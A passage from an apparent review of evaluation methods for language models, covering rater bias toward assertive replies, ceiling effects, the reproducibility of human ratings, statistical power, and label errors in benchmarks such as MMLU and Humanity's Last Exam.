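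The crowdworkers missed many errors, especially in assertive replies. They reported false statements and misrepresentations of the request at rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than the researchers did in cautious replies, and 17 to 22 points lower in assertive ones. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

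This is good evidence that a confident tone hides mistakes, although the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. But confidence is different from fluency, since someone can express doubt in perfect English. Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing fluency: some models were told to use short words and simple language, and others to use long words and technical terms. If ease of reading makes claims more believable, raters should miss more errors in the simple replies.

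The crowdworkers underreported factual errors more in simple replies than in complex ones. Their error rates were 13 to 20 points too low for simple replies and 8 to 14 points too low for complex ones. However, they reported about the same number of factual errors in both. The gap narrowed because the complex replies contained fewer factual errors, and the crowdworkers didn't notice the difference. This fits the idea that easy reading hides errors, but it is weaker evidence than the result for tone. Hosking and colleagues didn't test text with broken grammar, like the second Moon answer, so the experiment didn't measure how much bad grammar makes people doubt a true answer.

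Replies that seemed more assertive also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this may be deserved, because an assertive tone is appropriate when the model has the right answer. Still, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* concludes that a pleasing response is not necessarily useful.

### The ceiling

A simpler problem with fluency ratings is that most models now get nearly full marks. A ceiling effect occurs when so many outputs receive the top score that the scale can't measure further improvement.

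Suppose raters give one model a 5 for fluency on 90% of its outputs and another model a 5 on 95%, with a 4 on all the rest. The second model has half as many flawed outputs, but the averages are 4.90 and 4.95. Each model would need about 210 independent ratings for that gap to reach the usual 5% threshold for significance. About 30 each would be enough if the models differed by half a point and their ratings had a standard deviation of one point.

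Fluency ratings were already near the top of the scale before ChatGPT. Most of the summarisers in *SummEval* date from 2017 to 2019, and 13 of the 17 had average fluency scores between 4.74 and 4.94. Their average coherence scores ranged from 3.20 to 4.18, a spread about five times as wide. Steen and Markert dropped fluency from their study of summaries for this reason. Hosking and colleagues found fluency errors in fewer than 1% of their 900 outputs and left fluency out of their experiment on tone.

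Schmidtová and colleagues found that evaluators are using fluency and grammaticality as criteria less often, and suggest that people increasingly take them for granted. The share of human evaluations that mention faithfulness (sticking to the source or the facts) rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025, as researchers became more worried about models making things up.

A shift in research topics could explain some of the decline. In machine translation papers, 24% of human evaluations mention fluency and only 2% mention coherence. In dialogue papers, the figures are 18% and 19%. If researchers wrote fewer translation papers and more dialogue papers, mentions of fluency would become less common even if researchers in each field valued it as much as before. Some evaluators have also replaced the term "fluency". Kocmi and colleagues asked raters about "naturalness", which overlaps with what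 others call fluency.

Their results show how close the leading models of 2025 were. The ten best, which included GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4, averaged between 5.93 and 6.22 out of 7 for coherence and between 5.57 and 5.94 for naturalness. These scores left some room for improvement, but ratings would need to be very consistent to rank ten models within four-tenths of a point of each other.

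In machine translation, *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes human evaluation as in an "arms race" with system quality. As translations improve, differences between raters can outweigh differences between models and lead developers to choose the wrong model. One response is to use harder test sets. The 2025 report on the field's main annual competition is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

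### Where fluency still separates systems

Another response is to give raters more time, since a score near the maximum may only mean that they missed the faults. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) compared how different raters judged English-to-Russian translations by seven leading systems from 2024 and a human translator. Raters in the official competition had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage from each system, while the 13 professional translators whom Popov and colleagues asked to judge a sample of the same translations spent more than six minutes.

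The translators found seven times as many errors, 4.66 per passage instead of 0.65. Their scores separated the eight sets of translations into seven groups, whereas seven of the eight were too close to tell apart with the official scores. Popov and colleagues had a third set of people follow the official method. They had to prove their English but didn't need experience as translators. They spent about two and a half minutes per passage and separated six groups, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new method.

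The translators scored fluency and accuracy separately, and the fluency scores separated the systems more clearly. On a scale from 1 to 100, the systems' fluency scores ranged from 69.0 to 84.1, and the human translator scored 87.1. Accuracy ranged from 71.4 to 83.7, and two systems scored higher than the human. Claude 3.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for fluency. A single score, or a fluency rating that covered only grammatical errors, would have hidden these differences.

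The study covers only one language pair, and most of the researchers work at Yandex, which makes one of the systems. The professional translators also used a different method from the other raters, so their skill and the method may both have affected the results. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the quality of such judgements objectively, and some of the extra errors may be matters of taste. Even so, the official raters' failure to distinguish between the systems doesn't show that the translations were equally good.

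Fluency also has more room to improve in languages with less training data. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people rated 50 translations from English into Kokborok, a language of northeast India, and the average fluency score was 3.70 out of 5. That leaves room for scores to differ between systems, but the study rated only one, so it doesn't show whether fluency scores would rank several systems correctly.

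Models can also struggle with larger languages, particularly in their spoken forms. Kocmi and colleagues also asked models to summarise reviews in Egyptian Arabic, the everyday spoken language of Egypt. GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 were clearly ahead, and every other model averaged below 5 out of 7. When translating into Egyptian Arabic, models mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. An Egyptian reader would find this an odd way to talk, even though every sentence might be grammatical. Across the summarisation task, models were weakest on naturalness.

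Coherence ratings have remained useful for longer than fluency ratings, at least for long texts, because the number of sentence pairs that might not fit together grows much faster than the number of sentences. A text of five sentences has ten pairs, while a text of fifty has 1,225. Most of those pairs will never cause a problem, but a model can write every sentence well and still contradict on page four what it wrote on page one. Schmidtová and colleagues found that interest in coherence has fallen and recovered over the years, while interest in grammaticality has mostly declined.

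Coherence may have lost this advantage in short answers. The 16 models that answered questions for Kocmi and colleagues scored higher for coherence than for naturalness, and their coherence scores varied less. The raters saw only some of the questions, partly because others had produced very long answers, where coherence is most likely to fail. Long answers take longer to judge, and raters may still disagree about them. Even after *SummEval*'s experts had reviewed their scores together, coherence was one of the two criteria on which they differed most.

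## Whether human ratings can be repeated

A direct way to test human ratings is to repeat the evaluation with new raters and compare the results. Researchers seldom do this, and often they couldn't. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that outsiders could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations from public information alone.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes ReproNLP, a coordinated series of exercises in which research groups rerun published evaluations in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies computers and human language. The 2025 round added eight repeats. Together with the 2023 and 2024 rounds, it gives results for 26 evaluations, each covering one criterion. Eighteen of these have two repeats and eight have one.

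For the main part of the exercise, the original authors supplied details well beyond those in their papers, and the organisers asked the labs not to discuss their repeats with one another. All these evaluations had cooperative authors, so a typical published evaluation may be harder to repeat.

### Measuring the gap between studies

The organisers compare scores using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The measure comes from metrology, the science of measurement. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) introduces it with the example of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings over 30 years gave results from 87.2 to 92 grams, and the biggest drop came after conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion. Because the coefficient has no units, researchers can use it to compare the spread of weights with the spread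 of ratings.

An ordinary coefficient of variation tends to be too low when there are only two or three results. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, corrects for this and calls the corrected version CV*:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* ÷ m

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores and s* is the standard deviation corrected for small samples. A higher CV* means the score is less repeatable. The neck ring's CV* is 2.61. For human evaluations, Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor.

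The rating scale also has to start at zero. Otherwise the same ratings would seem more repeatable on a scale from 1 to 7 than on one from 0 to 6, because the mean would be a point higher. In an evaluation of computer-written Dutch football reports, shifting the scale to start at zero raised the CV* for fluency from 13.5 to 16.4.

One of the repeated evaluations concerns a program by Yao and colleagues that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five people rated the readability of its output from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.71. Five new raters gave it 3.85. The CV* follows in three steps:

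1. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
2. The standard deviation of two numbers is the gap between them divided by √2, so it is 0.86 ÷ 1.414, or 0.608. The correction for two studies divides this by 0.798, which gives 0.762.
3. Dividing 0.762 by 3.28 gives 0.232. Multiplying by 1 + 1/8 and then by 100 gives 26.14.

With only two studies, the corrections almost cancel out, so CV* is nearly the gap as a percentage of the mean. Here, the gap of 0.86 is 26.2% of the mean of 3.28.

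### Scores and rankings

A CV* of 26 does not show whether the systems stayed in the same order, so it may be less worrying than it sounds. The table compares Yao and colleagues' evaluation with one by Reif and colleagues, in which six people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well rewritten sentences kept the original meaning.

| Evaluation | System | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
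| Yao: readability, 1 to 5 | Reference questions and answers | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| | Yao and colleagues' program | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| | Rival program | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |
| Reif: meaning, 0 to 100 | Paraphrase | 90.29 | 45.81 | 65.17 |
| | Unsupervised translation | 86.76 | 73.32 | 16.74 |
| | Augmented zero-shot | 86.47 | 65.10 | 28.11 |
| | Dual RL | 85.29 | 68.24 | 22.14 |
| | Human | 85.29 | 74.81 | 13.05 |
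| | Zero-shot | 69.71 | 49.44 | 33.92 |

Yao and colleagues' new raters gave every program lower scores but ranked them in the same order. In the repeat of Reif and colleagues' evaluation, the paraphrasing system went from best to worst, and only six of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order, fewer than the 7.5 expected by chance. Some of these reversals are unsurprising because four of the original scores were within 1.5 points of one another, but the paraphrasing system's fall of 44 points is harder to explain.

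The average CV* is 25.85 for the first evaluation and 29.86 for the second, both of which count as medium. Belz and colleagues therefore also report correlations and the share of pairs that keep their order. They have seen several evaluations with a mediocre CV* and an excellent ranking, but none with an excellent CV* and a terrible ranking.

CV* also depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. In an evaluation by August and colleagues, two people checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms for errors. Both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions in the original study and 57% in the repeat, which gives a CV* of 112. If the researchers had reported the remaining definitions, 84% and 43%, the same judgements would have given a CV* of 64. This may partly explain why counts of rare faults have such high CV* values. The worst result, 149.72, is for a count of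 redundancies.

Two studies are also too few to show how much the results of a third would vary. For the football reports, Belz calculated a 95% confidence interval of −3.26 to 4.65 for the standard deviation of the fluency score. The lower bound is impossible because a standard deviation can't be negative, and the upper bound is most of the width of the scale.

### Fluency and coherence

Three of the 26 evaluations measured fluency, and each has two repeats. Their CV* values are 9.89, 21.99 and 26.87, from just inside the "good" range to the upper part of the "medium" range. The only CV* value for coherence is 21.12.

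Results from the same paper tend to be similar, so these values don't show whether fluency is more or less repeatable than other criteria. The fluency score of 9.89 comes from a paper that also reported 2.83 for non-redundancy and 7.18 for informativeness. The coherence score comes from a paper by Puduppully and Lapata, which also reported 22.36 for grammaticality and 20.48 for conciseness. The raters, the outputs and the rating method may affect repeatability more than the criterion does.

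The coherence result is also worse than its CV* suggests. Raters compared summaries of basketball games from five sources, including a program that fills in templates. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) reports the scores, which could range from −100 to 100. The template program came last for coherence in the original study (−52.92) and in one repeat (−20.00), but first in the other repeat (25.42).

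Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, failed to reproduce a fluency evaluation that compared a language model with several other systems. Their raters were more inclined than the original raters to prefer one of the responses. The researchers had limited information about the original study and no access to its raters or individual answers, so they could not trace the difference to particular people or outputs.

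### What goes with better repeatability

Some human evaluations give very similar results when repeated. In one by Hosking and Lapata, people chose which of two outputs was closer in meaning to the original text. The best system scored 58, 57 and 57 in three separate studies, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the four systems ranked in the same order each time.

Belz and colleagues looked for features that such evaluations share, and the clearest is a larger number of raters. Of 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, 13 had a CV* below 23. Of 11 evaluations in which the original study and every repeat used six raters or fewer, eight had a CV* above 25, and the three exceptions all come from one paper.

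Evaluations with fewer response options also tended to be more repeatable. Seven of the evaluations with a CV* below 11 offered raters three options or fewer, such as "yes" and "no". Belz and colleagues suspect that mentally demanding judgements are less repeatable. Checking scientific definitions for errors gave one of the highest CV* values, 58.71, but that evaluation had only two raters.

Comparative rating has a better average CV* than direct rating, at 16.35 against 23.06, but these averages cover only eleven and ten evaluations respectively, some of them from the same paper. Without two very poor results, the average for direct rating would be 14.55. Direct rating also has the better median, at about 18.2 against 20.48. The averages combine evaluations repeated once with evaluations repeated twice, although Belz and colleagues warn that CV* values from these two groups are not directly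 comparable.

The number of raters may explain more of the difference in CV* than the method does. Two direct evaluations had more than 40 raters in the repeat, and their CV* values were 3.44 and 10.46. Two comparative evaluations had only three or four raters per study, and their values were 28.16 and 33.89. Four evaluations are too few to settle this, but they suggest that switching to comparisons won't make a study with three raters repeatable.

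CV* also favours comparisons over direct ratings in a way that may not matter to someone choosing a system. A strict group of raters can lower every direct rating, as Yao and colleagues' second group did, and this worsens CV* even if the ranking stays the same. Strict raters can't lower every score in a comparison, because one system's score can fall only if another's rises.

### When two repeats conflict

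If one repeat confirms a study and another contradicts it, a third group of raters could help settle the matter, at further expense. Belz and colleagues used language models as judges instead. They replaced each original rater of an output with a different model, gave it nearly the same instructions as the rater, and combined the answers in the same way as the original study.

They did this for three evaluations in which a repeat had disagreed with the original. For the scientific definitions, the original raters had found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' output. The new raters found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, with little difference between the systems. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85%, which supports the original ranking. For Reif and colleagues' sentences, the models' results fell between those of the two human studies and did not resolve the disagreement.

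The third case compared two summarisers by average rank, where 1 is best. The first summariser ranked better in the original study and one repeat, and the second ranked better in the other repeat. The models also ranked the first one better, but the average ranks were 1.33 and 1.35, which is only weak evidence of a difference.

Huidrom and Belz had earlier tested the idea on three other conflicts, using twelve combinations of models. In nearly every comparison, the models' scores agreed strongly with the original study and one repeat, and disagreed with the other repeat. For the coherence of basketball summaries, the scores correlated with the original at 0.96 and 0.98, and with the repeat they disagreed with at −0.55 and −0.63. The results for grammaticality were less clear.

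Huidrom and Belz suggest that software errors could explain some of the results that differed from the others. A bug may have reversed the plus and minus signs in the basketball study. In another repeat, the scores had almost no correlation with any other set, perhaps because someone had matched ratings to the wrong outputs. If so, the failure isn't evidence about the quality of the raters. Alternatively, a repeat may have recruited unusual people by chance, which needn't mean that anyone did poor work.

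This method is somewhat circular, since researchers normally validate model judges against human ratings. Huidrom and Belz recommend it only when several different models agree strongly with one another and with one of the human results, and disagree strongly with the other. Even then, the models could share a bias, and a defensible minority view among raters would look like a mistake.

### How small studies fail

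Repeats can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, because chance has a large effect on small studies. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read in full 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer texts written by computers. Among the papers that gave the figures, the median study had three raters and 170 samples, and the number of samples ranged from ten to 23,040.

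Only 9% of the papers reported statistical metrics, and none used a power analysis to decide how many samples to collect. Mei and colleagues also checked for 20 details that a reader would need to judge or repeat a study:

- 85% of papers gave the number of samples and 77% the number of raters.
- About half included the guidelines for raters.
- 46% reported how far raters agreed.
- 29% mentioned what the raters were paid.

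The median paper reported seven of the 20 details, and none reported them all. Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a brief mention, so the real gaps are probably larger. Their percentages are approximate because the audit is itself a form of human rating. In a trial on five papers, their assistants matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51.

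Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose two models answer the same 170 prompts, and raters score every answer from 1 to 5. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts one model's average rating from the other's. Let's assume that these differences have a standard deviation of one point. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the overall result, is then:

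standard error = 1 ÷ √170 = 0.077

To have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% threshold, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power:

smallest gap the study can reliably detect = 2.8 × 0.077 = 0.21 points

If the true gap is only 0.1 points, the power is about 26%, so an exact repeat of a study that found this gap would miss it about three times in four. Reaching 80% power would take about 785 prompts. Any significant estimate would also exaggerate the gap, because it has to exceed 0.15 points to be significant. A repeat would then seem disappointing even if both studies were done honestly and carefully.

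This calculation is optimistic because it treats raters as interchangeable. Suppose each rater slightly favours one model's style, and these preferences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Averaging three raters leaves an uncertainty of 0.2 ÷ √3, or 0.115, and adding prompts does not reduce it. The combined standard error is √(0.077² + 0.115²), or 0.139, so the smallest detectable gap rises to 0.39 points. With twelve raters who each score everything, it would be 0.27 or less. The assumed standard deviations will not fit every study, but few evaluators know the values for their own.

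For pairwise choices without ties, 170 comparisons are enough to reliably detect a preference only if people choose the better model at least 61% of the time. A slightly improved model might win only 52% or 53% of comparisons with the previous version.

Human evaluation of longer texts is also becoming less common. Using an automated filter, Mei and colleagues found it in 66% of papers on such texts at the Association for Computational Linguistics' main annual conference in 2023, and in 44% in 2025. Some of the remaining studies use human ratings to check model judges. If those ratings come from three people and cover too few samples, the model judge may look better or worse than it is.

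### Crowdworkers and experts

Repeating a human evaluation usually requires new raters, so it matters whether different kinds of raters give the same answers. For *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues collected scores from five crowdworkers and three experts for each news summary. The crowdworkers had completed at least 10,000 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with an approval rate of 97% or higher. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

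When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the experts' scores and the crowdworkers' scores for each summary, the correlation between the two was close to zero. A summary that earned 5.0 from the experts on all four criteria got between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers gave the "camera camera camera" summary 2.8 for fluency, more than a point above the experts' score, and seemed to treat the repetition as a factual problem rather than a fluency problem.

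The crowdworkers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41. Agreement within one group therefore doesn't guarantee that another group will agree with it. Crowdworkers might agree because they share a general impression of each summary.

The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements. They could see one another's first scores, so some of the increase may come from correcting mistakes and some from deferring to colleagues. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical. Three new experts working separately might agree less with the final scores than these three agreed with one another.

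Later researchers mostly use the expert scores. Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, test an automatic measure of summary quality on those scores alone, and cite several other papers that do the same. This is reasonable because the crowdworkers missed many obvious faults, but it means that these researchers judge their measures against the opinions of three people.

The near-zero correlation is for individual summaries, so the two groups might still rank the summarisers similarly. Steen and Markert found that disagreements about single summaries largely averaged out across a system's summaries. The correlation also doesn't show that only specialists can rate well. In Popov and colleagues' study, careful raters with no experience as translators separated most of the systems.

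### Training, more raters and better records

Training raters is the most obvious remedy, but few evaluators seem to use it. Only 22% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read described any procedure for ensuring rating quality, such as training, a pilot study or a second check. Training probably helps most when raters misunderstand the question. It can also produce agreement only among raters trained by the same team, so another lab would have to repeat the training to get the same scores.

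Adding raters reduces the effect of any one person's taste, but it costs more. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many raters are enough, using three existing collections of human judgements. In one of them, 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

They drew items and raters at random from these, many times, to imitate repeated studies. In each imitation, they created one artificial model that matched the human judgements and a copy of it with some random changes. They then checked how many ratings a significance test needed to tell the two apart.

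Pandita and colleagues found that the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy between two models depended on whether they accounted for who gave each rating. In a collection of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity, with 30% of the second model's answers changed, 500 ratings seemed to be enough. But the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments, and when the researchers took this into account, the test needed 2,500 ratings. An evaluator who treats all ratings as independent may therefore believe that a study is five times as informative as it is.

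Steen and Markert dealt with the same problem during the analysis, using ordinal regression with a separate effect for each rater. Both methods require a record of who gave each rating. Pandita and colleagues complain that published datasets often leave this out.

They also compared adding items with adding raters per item. For measures that compare a model with the whole spread of human answers, the best design for the safety conversations used up to 100 raters per item, even if that left only ten items. For measures based on the most popular answer, the best design for the toxicity data used one rater per item and as many items as possible. The usual three to five raters per item is often a poor compromise. These results come from judgements of safety, toxicity and offensiveness, on which people disagree. Judgements of fluency might need fewer raters.

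Better records would make it possible to repeat rating studies. The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a standard form on which researchers record how they ran a study. Belz selects 18 of its questions, including how many raters took part, what training they had and the exact wording of what they were asked, and adds four about matters such as the test data. Two studies that match on all 22 points should produce matching results, but a different result is unsurprising if they differ on some.

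Datasheets can't record everything, however, and Mei and colleagues point out that usually nobody outside a research team checks whether its answers are accurate. The ReproNLP organisers at first tried to settle every unclear detail of the original studies, but gave up because it was not feasible and because a sound evaluation should produce similar results despite minor differences. If a model's lead disappears when the layout of the rating form changes, the lead is not reliable, even if a more detailed datasheet would explain why it disappeared.

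### Disagreement as information

All of these remedies treat disagreement as an error to reduce, but some researchers argue that it can be part of the result. Pandita and colleagues describe this view, known as perspectivism, which holds that raters disagree on subjects such as hate speech because their outlooks really differ. If so, an evaluator who keeps only the majority vote loses information they ought to have.

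Suppose 60% of a population would find a joke offensive and 40% would not. If a study uses three randomly chosen raters, the majority will call the joke offensive about 65% of the time. Two such studies will reach the same verdict only about 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, even if every rater answers carefully and would give the same answer again. With 101 raters in each study, the verdicts would match about 96% of the time. Large studies would also find roughly the same 60 to 40 split each time, which is more useful to know than the majority verdict.

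Some disagreements don't reflect different outlooks, such as when crowdworkers gave "camera camera camera" a middling score for fluency. Mei and colleagues warn that agreement figures mix real differences of opinion with the effects of unclear instructions. An evaluator can partly separate the two by asking raters to explain their scores, or by showing them a fault that other raters noticed. People will often correct an oversight, but they have less reason to change their minds about whether a joke is offensive.

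Treating disagreement as information also makes the choice of raters more important, because a split of 60 to 40 describes a particular population. One dataset that Pandita and colleagues used contains offensiveness judgements from 4,309 people in 21 countries. If researchers repeated the ratings with people from only one of those countries, they might find a different split without either study being wrong.

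## How expert-labelled benchmarks score a model and why the scores lose meaning

Human ratings vary with the rater. A static benchmark avoids this by fixing the human judgement in advance, so its scores are only as good as its questions and labels.

### From a question to a percentage

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they built *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. They wanted a harder test than MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, because leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

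Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each contributor supplied a question, a short, easily checked answer, and a written solution. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Before any person reviewed a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models of the time and rejected it if they could answer it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and a second round of review settled which questions to include. The reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After publishing the questions, the organisers offered rewards for reporting errors and recruited students to solve a sample from scratch.

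An evaluator sends the model each question and asks for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. A second model, o3-mini, finds the final answer in the response and decides whether it matches the label. It can accept a fraction in place of a decimal, but it is told not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. A correct answer therefore counts as a mistake if the label is wrong.

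The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer matches the expert's. Each question counts equally, so subjects with more questions have more influence. On HLE's text-only questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%. Much of that lead came from mathematics, which HLE emphasises. If HLE's eight subject groups had counted equally, o3-mini would have scored about 10.0% and DeepSeek-R1 about 8.5%.

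The first scores on HLE were low partly because its makers had removed questions that models could answer. GPT-4o, one of the models used for this filtering, scored 2.7%. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone could earn up to 4.8%. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

### Comparing an answer with a label

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Exact match was the most common scoring method, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for at least some questions. In the simplest form of exact match, a program compares the model's answer with the label character by character, perhaps ignoring capitalisation and punctuation.

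But the program first has to find the answer, which a model may bury in a paragraph or give in the wrong format. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. For 154 of the questions, the program couldn't extract an answer from GPT-5 nano, a small model. If an evaluator counted those as wrong, the model could score at most 89.7%, however well it understood the images.

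Multiple choice makes answers easy to compare but rewards guessing. A model that knows the answers to 68% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options will score about 76%, because a quarter of its guesses will be right. It may also reach the right option by ruling out the others, which it couldn't do if it had to produce the answer itself.

For code, evaluators usually run unit tests, which feed the model's program some inputs and check the outputs. Suppose the task is to find the median of a list. A test might supply 3, 1 and 2 and check that the program returns 2. Any program that works will pass, so evaluators don't need to predict how the model will write it. But a program that sorts the list and returns one middle number gives the wrong answer for 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the median is 2.5. If the tests include no list of even length, the faulty program can still get full marks.

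Translations and summaries have no single right answer, so some metrics measure how many words an output shares with a reference text. One common version combines precision, the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "The museum is open on Mondays". The output "The museum is not open on Mondays" has a precision of 6/7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.92. "You can visit every Monday" shares no exact word with the reference and scores 0, although it is correct. Dhar and colleagues collect decades of complaints that overlap metrics miss differences in grammar and meaning. More elaborate metrics handle some of these cases, but their language-analysis software can introduce errors.

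### How much of a score is chance

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a different score. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, its result on that question is 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). For n independent questions, the standard error of the average is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

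A model that scores 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, so it is 90% plus or minus 4 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions. With 2,500 questions, it would be plus or minus 1.2 points.

The formula gives results that are too optimistic if some questions are nearly the same. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, found ten pairs of identically worded questions in one dataset, and four of those pairs also had identical answer options. A model that gets one question in a pair right will probably get the other right too, so the second question adds little information.

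Comparing two models is easier than measuring either of them, because they can answer the same questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) gives the results for two models on 1,273 questions:

| | Qwen3.8-27B correct | Qwen3.8-27B incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Luna Decisions correct** | 1,106 | 28 |
| **GPT-6 Luna Decisions incorrect** | 92 | 47 |

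Qwen scores 94.1% and GPT-6 Luna Decisions scores 89.1%, a gap of 5.0 points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the gap would be uncertain by about 2.2 points either way. Because they answered the same questions, only those that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the gap, and the uncertainty falls to about 1.7 points. Comparing models this way requires no extra data, but Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

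Models can also give different answers when they repeat a test. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but only four were the same. Counting a problem as solved if either attempt succeeded raises the score to eight problems (17%). Evaluators call this score pass@2, and it isn't comparable with a score from one attempt.

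### Wrong labels

A larger benchmark reduces sampling error but not the effect of wrong labels. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports a check by 14 experts of 100 questions from each of MMLU's subjects, and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions did. About a third had the wrong label, and many of the others were unclear or had more than one correct answer. Some mistakes probably arose when people or programs copied questions from their sources. In chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and option D disappeared.

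*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of imperfect human checking on a score, and it works for wrong labels as well:

measured accuracy = s × true accuracy + α × (1 − true accuracy)

Here s is the probability that a right answer receives a mark, and α is the probability that a wrong answer does. If 6% of the labels on a four-option test are wrong, a right answer receives a mark 94% of the time. A wrong answer receives one only if the label is wrong and the model chose the same wrong option. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, 2% of wrong answers receive a mark.

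A model that answers every question correctly therefore scores 94%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.94 × 80% + 0.02 × 20%, or 75.6%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 18.4, but the better model stays ahead. For MMLU, 94% is a rough estimate of a perfect model's score, because some of the faulty questions are only unclear and the model might still choose the answer the benchmark marks as correct.

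Wrong labels can change the order of models if they affect some models more than others. Gema and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to joint first once they removed the faulty questions. This change in rank may be mostly chance. The model originally scored 57% and the joint leaders 60%, a gap of three questions out of a hundred, and only about 43 questions remained after the removal.

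HLE probably has a larger share of wrong labels than MMLU, partly because its makers kept only questions that models appeared to fail. If a label is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes this filter. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 500 of them with wrong labels, and the models can solve 80% of the rest. The filter removes 7,600 correctly labelled questions and keeps 1,900, along with nearly all the 500 mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to about 21% before human review. Reviewers then have to find those errors, often without fully checking the solution.

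Estimates of HLE's errors depend on who does the checking and what counts as an error:

- Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Question authors could defend their answers. If one dissenting reviewer were enough to reject a question, the second figure would be 25%.
- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or physically impossible answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.
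- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, because they lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

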